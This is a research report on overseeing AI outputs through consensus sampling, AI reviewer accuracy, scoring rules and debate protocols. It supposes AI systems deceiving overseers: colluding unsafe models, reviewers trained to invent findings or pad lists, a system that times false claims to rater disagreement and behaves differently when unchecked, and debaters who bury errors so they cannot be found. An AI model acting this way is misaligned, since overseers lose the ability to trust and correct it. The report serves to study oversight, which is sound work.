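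How much a perfect check could add to a panel's choice depends on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave each selection method the same 12 candidate answers per question. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the answer favoured by a panel of models was right 56.7% of the time. A perfect check, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, did no better. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's choice was right 35.9% of the time and the perfect check's 53.0%, so the panel passed over a correct answer on 17% of them. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice.

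Discussion among the models doesn't necessarily preserve a correct minority view. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which several AI agents discuss a medical case and give a joint answer. A wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in about 5% of cases. The agents nearly always repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence.

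### Long outputs rarely overlap

Consensus sampling can also reject good outputs that aren't original. Suppose two safe models are identical except that, at every word, each has a 5% chance of producing a word the other never would. Over 100 words, their overlap is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If a third, unsafe model assigns zero probability to every output they share, then Z, the chance that a round produces an output, is about 0.003, and four rounds end in abstention 99% of the time.

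The method's forerunner had the same difficulty. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split a training set in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half. They trained a model on each half and sampled in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which suppresses any passage that only one model has memorised. Although trained the same way, the two models differed at every token (a word or part of a word). The gap per token was 13% of the text's natural unpredictability for a small pair of models and 7% for a larger pair.

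Such gaps may build up more slowly than in the 5% example. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model adapts to the text so far, so it will probably continue the punctuation style of the first half even if it would have started with another. They also expect more overlap on short or tightly specified answers, such as yes/no answers or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, they suggest having large models supply short hints and a small trusted model write the text. A clever idea from one large model could then reach the output without that model writing the text.

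### Shared errors pass the test

When several models make the same mistake, a false acceptance becomes likely. The guarantee still holds, but it gives little protection because even the s safest models have a high risk.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens with two models. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

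p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of the false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%.

Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared false acceptances. In one of the study's comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, the rate rose slightly. The first term of the formula depends only on how often each model errs, so a more diverse pair gains little if the second model is less accurate. Choosing closely related models is still a bad idea. Kim and colleagues found two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, that gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

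Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was about as informative as 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so an overseer can't infer the risk of a joint failure from how often two models err together. No voting rule can get those problems right, because no model answered them correctly.

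Models that fail on the same question don't always give the same wrong answer, and consensus is much safer when their answers differ. Liu found that all four models in a panel agreed on a wrong answer for none of the competition problems but for 3% of the graduate-level science questions. Shared errors were more common on the difficult medical cases in *ClinEdge* (2026). All seven systems tested failed on 11 of 32 cases, and a majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

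### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes the s candidates that were most likely to be accepted. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities, then returns the candidate with the largest sum.

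Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and R = 2, and both rounds fail. One rejected candidate had probabilities of 0.02, 0.015 and 0.01, which gave it an 83% chance of acceptance. The other had probabilities of 0.30, 0.001 and 0.001, which gave it a 1% chance. The fallback compares only the largest probability of each, 0.02 against 0.30, so it returns the second candidate. It can therefore return a proposal to which only one model gave a high probability, whether that proposal is brilliant or malicious.

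The fallback is meant to stop unsafe models from blocking harmless answers by giving them very low probabilities. Looking at the largest probabilities defeats that attack, but it also removes the protection against lone candidates. The bound on the risk becomes

R × (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × F,

where F is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible for large R, which is true only if R is large compared with 1/Z. With Z = 0.01 and R = 4, the term is 0.96 × F. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the cases where ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained.

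The experiments used simulated unsafe models and counted how often the final response came from a safe or an unsafe model, but did not measure whether the response was harmful.

| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe / unsafe / abstains | Reliable Consensus Sampling: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4% / 7.8% / 71.8% | 82.9% / 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% / 11.7% / 72.5% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
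| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% / 15.6% / 83.0% | 67.9% / 32.1% |

With unsafe models in the minority, 83% of the new method's answers came from safe models, compared with 72% for ordinary consensus sampling. But in the same setting under collusion, the new method returned an unsafe model's response about twice as often per question as ordinary consensus sampling did. On these figures, an overseer that must have an answer every time would prefer the new method, while one that can pass unanswered questions to a person has less reason to accept the extra unsafe responses.

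## How often are an AI's extra findings right?

The more often an AI's extra findings are right, the more an overseer loses by ignoring them. The rate varies widely. In the study by Cao and colleagues, most of the items that only one model listed were wrong, whereas the AI judges in *PROBE* confirmed most of the unmatched bugs they examined. The rate depends a lot on what the AI claims and who decides whether the claim is right.

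### Criticisms that no human reviewer made

The most detailed evidence comes from scientific peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents saw the manuscripts from before peer review. They could read the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, but not the publishers' sites, where they might have found the finished paper or its reviews.

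Each scientist first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then rated correct criticisms as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist also judged whether its evidence was sufficient.

About 26% of the AI criticisms matched no human criticism (95% interval 16% to 35%). The table compares these criticisms with the rest.

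| | Unmatched AI criticisms | Matched AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Significant, if correct | 57.6% | 63.5% |
| Sufficient evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Met all three criteria | 48.1% | 54.8% |

Chance could explain the differences in correctness and evidence, but not the other two. Lacking a counterpart was therefore almost no indication of whether a criticism was correct, and only a weak indication of whether it mattered. For comparison, 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best-rated human reviewer were correct, as were 79.1% of those by the worst-rated one. The unmatched AI criticisms were closer in accuracy to the worst-rated reviewer's, but they met all three criteria as often as the best-rated reviewer's did (48.2%), because the correct ones were more often significant.

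These rates describe the AI's best few criticisms. The instructions limited each AI review to five items, asked for the most significant problems, advised against speculation and allowed an empty list. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human ones 8.8. The limit probably also kept the unmatched share low, since human reviewers are most likely to raise the biggest problems too.

The evidence is mixed on whether a longer list would be less accurate. The researchers also built an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge applies the same three criteria. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from 5 criticisms to 15, it wrote twice as many, and the share that met all three criteria stayed at about 95%. Another reviewing tool, which used Claude Opus 4.7 with no limit, wrote 18.6 criticisms per paper, and 58% of them met the criteria. When the same model ran in the researchers' own tool with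 a limit of 5, 71% did.

Of the scientists' 260 comments on weaknesses in the AI criticisms, 54 concerned ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give outsiders enough detail to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but the expert replied that CERN keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to publish it. Another 37 concerned claims that a paper lacked something it actually contained. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China did not correct a known bias in climate models, although lines 489 to 496 described the correction. Anyone with the paper can refute that claim by finding the passage, but dismissing the complaint about CERN requires knowledge of the field.

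### How reliable the sorting and the ratings are

To match criticisms, the researchers split each one into its target, its claim about that target, and its evidence. Two criticisms matched if they had the same target and made the same claim, even if their evidence differed. For example, if one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to tell apart, the criticisms have the same target but make different claims, so they don't match.

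There were 65,704 pairs to compare, too many for people, so GPT-5.4 did the sorting. On 164 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it recognised 87.1% of the true matches and 96.8% of the non-matches. If it reports a share p of matches, the corrected share is

(p − 0.032) / 0.840.

The 0.032 is its false-match rate, and the 0.840 is its 87.1% hit rate minus that false-match rate, calculated before rounding. For example, it matched 6% of the pairs from two different human reviewers, and the correction reduces that to about 3%.

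The correction adjusts the totals but doesn't show which criticisms GPT-5.4 put in the wrong group. Each AI criticism was compared with about 25 human ones. If each comparison had an independent 3.2% chance of producing a false match, a criticism with no real counterpart would be falsely matched to at least one human criticism 56% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the hand-labelled pairs included many difficult ones. Still, misplaced criticisms make the two groups look more alike, so the real gap in correctness may be larger than 2.6 percentage points.

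The ratings are uncertain too. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.28. This is partly because they rated nearly everything correct. Two raters who each marked 89% of the criticisms correct at random would agree 80% of the time. For the AI criticisms alone, the scientists agreed about correctness 87.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. They therefore disagreed on about one AI criticism in eight, far more than the difference in correctness ratings between matched and unmatched criticisms. They agreed on the significance of AI criticisms only 59% of the time.

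### Agreement between AI reviewers

An overseer might ask a second AI to support a finding that no human made. In the peer review study, 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for a human and an AI.

Review length explains part of this gap. If two reviewers raise the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%, but if they raise the same nine points, only 9 of 81 match, or 11%. The AI reviews contained about four criticisms and the human ones about nine, so even identical human reviews would have scored lower than the AI reviews did. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers still overlapped far more than the humans, and the scientists complained about the repetition in 28 of their comments.

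Agreement between reviewers supports a finding only if they are more likely to repeat a correct finding than a false one. Suppose a finding has an 82% chance of being correct, and a second AI would repeat it 30% of the time if it were correct and 20% of the time if it were false. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to 87%. If instead a second human would repeat it 5% of the time if it were correct and 0.5% if it were false, agreement multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the chance to 98%. These numbers are invented, but models do tend to repeat each other's errors, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions.

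Human reviewers raise the same criticisms so rarely that a criticism's absence from their reviews is weak evidence against it. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another human's review of the same paper. An overseer who dismissed every unmatched criticism would also dismiss most of a second expert's criticisms.

### Comments on code

AI reviewers of code produce even more unmatched findings. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review*, Bansal (2026) had a model review 50 completed code changes from four philosophical perspectives, such as scepticism and Confucianism. Of its 601 findings, 75% were about problems that human reviewers had not mentioned. Bansal judged none of the findings false. This result deserves little weight because Bansal built the system and was the only rater. A finding also counted as false only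 if the problem did not exist, so trivial remarks could pass.

A more cautious scheme comes from Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, a test of AI reviewers on code changes that human engineers had discussed. It has three labels:

- *confirmed*, if the comment raises the same issue as a human comment;
- *plausible*, if the comment is factually correct but no human made it;
- *fabricated*, if the comment refers to code the model was not shown or makes a false claim.

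An unmatched comment is therefore not necessarily an error. GPT-5.2 applied the labels to comments by eight models, most of them now old, on 100 changes. The average share of a model's comments that it labelled as fabricated ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B, and was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate among unmatched comments must be higher, because a confirmed comment can't be fabricated. For example, if 20% of a model's comments are confirmed and 23% are fabricated, 29% of its unmatched comments are fabricated.

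The models worked from short extracts of about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so anything they wrote about the rest of the program was a guess. An agent that can open every file should fabricate less. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When Kumar had a second model label 127 of the comments, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 79%.

### Defects the answer key missed

Many benchmarks label a program correct because it passed a set of tests. If no test uses an input that makes the program fail, a reviewer who reports the defect appears to be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found that this happens often. It repeats an experiment by Jin and Chen, who asked models to judge short programs, explain their verdicts and propose fixes. Jin and Chen's models rejected 60.7% of the programs labeled correct. Six models from 2026, scored the same way, rejected 20.3%.

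Farrag then checked the labels. For one of the benchmarks, the original software defined its tests but never ran them. After an audit with stronger tests, 424 programs still counted as correct, and the models' average rejection rate for these was 16.0%. At least one model had rejected 135 of them, and Farrag compared each of the 135 with its written requirements:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Defective, already shown by earlier checks | 38 |
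| Defective, newly confirmed | 39 |
| Requirements ambiguous | 29 |
| No defect found | 23 |
| Earlier classification kept | 6 |

More than half of the rejected programs really were defective. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell from 16.0% to 5.9%.

Most of these rejections were more than lucky guesses. For 29 of the 39 newly confirmed programs, a model that rejected the program had named the defect. Farrag also checked 82 cases in which a model's fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs for the same input. The requirements allowed the input in 64 of these cases, and they supported the fix in 57 of the 64 and the "correct" program in two.

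The corrected rate may be too favourable to the models. Farrag looked for defects mainly in rejected programs, so accepted ones may have undiscovered defects, and he therefore keeps 16.0% as the main result. Some of the defects are minor. In 22 of the 39 programs, the only failure occurred at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large to store in the usual way. If programs with only that kind of defect count as correct, the false rejection rate is 8.7%.

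The answer key greatly affects how reliable a reviewer seems. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are defective and the models reject nearly all 10. At a false rejection rate of 16.0%, they also reject about 14 sound programs, so only 41% of their rejections are right. At 5.9%, they reject about five sound programs, and 65% are right.

Sometimes no answer key exists and experts have to vote. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) looked for errors in written descriptions of old business software. One model reads the program and writes a question, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, along with its answer. Another model answers the same question from the description alone. If the program gives 15% and the description gives 20%, the mismatch is a finding.

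Five specialists voted on 24 such findings that had passed screening by a model. They judged 15 genuine and 7 false, and tied on 2. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the genuine share is wide, from 43% to 79%. The specialists agreed poorly overall. They unanimously confirmed six of seven findings about data and business rules, but were divided on those about screens and navigation, where the answer depends on what the replacement system has to preserve.

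Erata and colleagues also compared their method with professional analysts' audit of another system. The method flagged 33 of the 43 requirements the analysts had flagged, and 374 of the 829 they had not. Because the audit was not exhaustive, Erata and colleagues do not treat those 374 as false alarms.

### Security reports

Maintainers of open-source software now have to sort AI findings every day. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how the maintainers classified 45 reports from an AI scan. They confirmed 5 as security vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, because its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

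So 91% of the reports described a real defect, but only 11% described a real vulnerability. Stenberg notes that the latter was below curl's average for 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another Stenberg post, curl confirmed about 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities after March 2026, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. A smaller sample initially had a lower rate of confirmed vulnerabilities. *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) mentions 22 issues from an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who presumably used OpenAI's models. A week later, the maintainers were treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

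Ignoring the reports would still be dangerous. Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October 2026 release would fix 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough for the maintainers to bring the release forward.

Most of the work is finding out which reports are valid. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl up 2026 summary* that reports arrive at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and are much better than before. Better reports take longer to assess. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each one takes hours to days, that many are duplicates because several people run the same tools, and that polished reports are often wrong about security. If 15% are confirmed, the maintainers assess six or seven reports for every vulnerability. At half a day each, that takes more than three working days before anyone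 starts on the fix, which is usually quick.

Other projects have the same problem. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey, which found that poor AI contributions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that anyone can now run a model to find potential flaws, so the hard part is working out which ones are real. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks outsiders can't help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them.

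*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects before contacting the maintainers. That is at most 5% of the findings, but it isn't a validity rate, because this kind of sorting can also remove duplicates and real but minor problems.

### What the scoring teaches a model

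Developers can use a scoring rule to train an AI reviewer as well as to test it. A reviewer trained this way learns from how the rule treats unmatched findings.

Suppose an AI is reviewing the export program and can report three things. The first is the bug that lets two exports overwrite each other, which the AI is 95% sure is real. Few reviewers would notice it, so there is a 10% chance that the reference includes it. The second is a remark that a name is confusing, which has a 60% chance of being right and a 55% chance of being in the reference. The third is an invented bug. Every rule gives 1 point for a finding that matches the reference, and the table shows the expected reward for each item under each rule.

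| Rule for unmatched findings | Overwriting bug | Naming remark | Invented bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors (−1) | −0.80 | +0.10 | −1.00 |
| Ignore (0) | +0.10 | +0.55 | 0 |
| Count as correct (+1) | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Perfect check (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) | +0.90 | +0.20 | −1.00 |

If unmatched findings count as errors, the AI scores best by leaving out the overwriting bug and reporting the naming remark. If a matched finding earns one point and an unmatched one loses c points, reporting a finding raises the expected score only when its chance of being in the reference exceeds c / (1 + c). Whether the finding is true matters only if it changes that chance. Training therefore teaches the model to predict what the human reviewers wrote and to leave out what they probably missed. A faulty answer key has the same effect. A model trained on the original labels in Farrag's experiment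 would have lost reward for naming real defects, just as tests that reject correct solutions penalise good programmers.

If unmatched findings count as correct, an invented bug raises the model's score as much as a real one. The model then scores highest by writing as many findings as it can, whether or not they are true.

Ignoring unmatched findings avoids both extremes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* does this by scoring reviewers only on the share of human concerns they recover. Invented findings don't change the score, but each additional guess might match a human concern, so a model trained this way would tend to produce long lists and leave the overseer to sort them.

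As a compromise, Kumar's scoring formula subtracts a quarter of the share of fabricated comments and, with a smaller weight, penalises reviews in which more than 70% of the comments are merely plausible. The second penalty discourages padding with trivial remarks, but it would also penalise a reviewer that mostly found real problems the humans had missed. Bansal's system would exceed the threshold even if every finding were valuable, because 75% of its findings were unmatched.

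Developers usually have to rely on a fallible judge, which won't always reward the right things as a perfect check would. Suppose the judge accepts 94% of real findings and 45% of false ones, close to the best rates that Shen and colleagues measured for AI code reviewers. The average reward is then 0.83 for the overwriting bug, 0.49 for the naming remark and −0.10 for the invented bug. The average for the invented bug is only slightly negative, and it would be positive if the judge accepted more than half of the false findings. Training would also push the model towards the kinds of invention the judge tends to accept, so the judge's error rate would probably rise.

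The automatic benchmark in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a judge that assesses each AI criticism on its merits, whether or not a human reviewer also made it. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But the researchers list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms as one of the judge's weaknesses. A model trained to score well with this judge could learn to add convincing detail to weak criticisms.

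### Findings chosen to mislead

These rates are averages over whatever the models happened to report, so they would be a poor guide to a system that chose its findings to steer the overseer towards a bad decision.

Suppose an honest reviewer makes 100 extra findings, of which 82 are right and 18 are ordinary mistakes that waste some time. Another system makes 98 correct findings and 2 whose proposed fixes open security holes, so it is right more often but does more harm. If the overseer examines 20 of its findings at random, the sample has a 64% chance of including neither harmful one. The backwards report about curl shows what such a finding could look like. It was presumably an honest mistake, but its proposed fix would have removed a protection in the name of security. The maintainers rejected it because they knew the code.

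A misleading system could also exploit the overseer's errors. The scientists in the peer review study gave opposite verdicts on one in eight AI criticisms, and a misleading system that could predict such disagreements would make its false claims where it expected them. The study's instructions to the AI reviewers also stated that experts would check their claims. A system that behaved differently when it expected no check could earn an excellent rating in such a study and still mislead an overseer later.

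A high rate of correct findings does not show that a system has reported everything it found. It could describe 19 real problems and leave out a security hole it would later use, and every finding the overseer checked would still be right.

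## Can debate test a proposal that has no rival?

An overseer can learn little from an AI's past accuracy about what is wrong with a particular proposal. The overseer needs arguments against the proposal itself, and debate is a way to get them. Two AI systems argue, and the overseer acts as judge, ruling after reading the arguments. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in which the winning debater gains exactly as much reward as the other loses.

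### Ruling on one disputed step

In the basic version, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater chooses what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it is.

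The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare the beaches or the weather, because the debate follows a single line of argument and ends at a point the judge can settle.

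Debate can expose a wrong count of prime numbers even if nobody offers a rival count. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and they repeat this until only one number is left, which takes at most 20 rounds. Alice is now making a false claim about that number, for instance that 999,999 is prime. The judge tests it and rules for Bob, still without knowing how many primes there are. Bob doesn't have to state a total either, because he only needs to know which half is wrong in each round.

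Irving and colleagues show that a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE by watching perfect debaters argue. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge who has to check the complete evidence for an answer can handle only the problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

People are less reliable than the judge in this theorem. Suppose the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference full of words the judge has never seen. A judge with basic mathematical training may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Alice can't move on to another lemma because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect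 this example to make readers uneasy and leave open whether people can judge such steps well enough.

The debaters also have to be about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute. The proposed solution is to have two copies of the same model debate each other.

### Two forms of debate

Two debaters can defend rival answers, as in the vacation example, or one can make a proposal and the other can criticize it. Only the second form fits a proposal that has no rival.

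A debate between rival answers shows which one is better. This is enough to test a proposal if the second debater can always find a better answer when one exists, because a poor proposal will then lose. But suppose an AI proposes a twenty-step plan for moving a company's records to a new system, and its opponent can only think of a clumsy alternative. The judge may well choose the first plan, even if its twelfth step destroys some of the records. The opponent could argue for leaving the records where they are, but it would then be acting as a critic, because its case would consist mainly of objections to the plan. Market making, a different procedure, draws on a wider set of answers.

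A critic needs only one good objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the calculation and cites a software library's documentation. The critic replies that the company's systems run a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the change.

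### A critic that offers no answer of its own

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this second form in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The critic, which is the same model in another role, sees the solution, agrees or disagrees with it, and argues for that verdict without offering a solution of its own. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from a set called ARC-AGI-2, and software could check the solutions to all of them.

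The study scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. The judge is right 80% of the time, but its F1 score is 0.89 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge reached a correct verdict by working through the problem on its own instead of relying on what the others said, as a share of all its correct verdicts.

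| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

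Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, and chance could explain the small differences in the other two. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown the solution alone, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, summarising the critic's view as if it were testimony. The code reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues made a related mistake when they named a defect and accepted the patch anyway.

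Where debate helped, it mainly led the judge to accept fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct ones it rejected stayed about the same. If 40 of 100 solutions are wrong, the judge would accept three or four fewer of them.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in these three pairings and did not measurably change the scores. In a check on the programming tasks, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap. An overseer could therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique, but that benefit is limited by what the critic knows. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's.

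Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that gained were also the most capable. In the later *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add mathematics problems and describe the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

The experiment also leaves open whether a critic can help judge truly novel proposals. The critics in the successful pairings could solve 61% to 74% of the problems on their own. A critic may often have worked out its own answer in private and objected because the proposer's was different. In that case the critic would be cross-checking the two answers, and the judge would see only the result. The study shows that a critic can help without presenting a rival answer, but not whether it could help if it were unable to produce one.

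### When somebody supplies the rival

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the first form. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had to defend one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges said which statement they believed, once before reading the debate and once after. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

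| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved human judgement, but consultancy did not. However, the percentages for debate fit a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that a final accuracy of 57.6% is better than the 50% expected from guessing. Among the AI judges in the table, chance could explain every change except GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI models' training data probably included most of the facts, so the debaters gave them less new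 information.

That explanation is encouraging for novel proposals, about which a judge usually knows little. However, exactly one of the two statements in this experiment was true, so any reason for the judges to doubt one was a reason to believe the other. An overseer of a novel proposal doesn't have this advantage. When a critic attacks a single proposal, a bad objection supports the proposal much less, because the critic may have overlooked a better objection.

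Two models that already disagree may help a judge more by working together than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently, with one of them correct. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges chose correctly 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 49.2% after debate, and 57.0% when they simply read separate arguments from the two models.

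The judges contributed little to the collaborative result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge whose choices Jiang and colleagues report accepted the shared answer almost every time. Most errors must therefore have occurred when the model with the right answer gave it up, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. An overseer who always believed the more accurate model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. The method also assumes that both models cooperate honestly, and it cannot be used when only one answer exists.

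### A flaw that neither side can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always tell which half is wrong, but real debaters often can't. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people acted as debaters and judges. According to BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

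Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a standard test and learns that it is a product of smaller numbers, but the test doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to identify it Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody is publicly known to be able to factor hard numbers of this size. If the rules require him to challenge one of Alice's claims, he has to guess. He will probably pick a true one and lose, even though Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

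Making Alice write out the whole argument won't always work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person could judge step by step may be too long even for the AI to produce. Debaters therefore have to examine selected parts of it, which makes obfuscation possible.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a protocol called prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, which moves the burden of finding a flaw to the side that makes the proposal:

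1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim.

If Alice can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins. In the example, he could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. His doubts add up to 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%, enough to undermine the whole argument. Alice can't show that any of these figures is wrong without knowing where the factors are.

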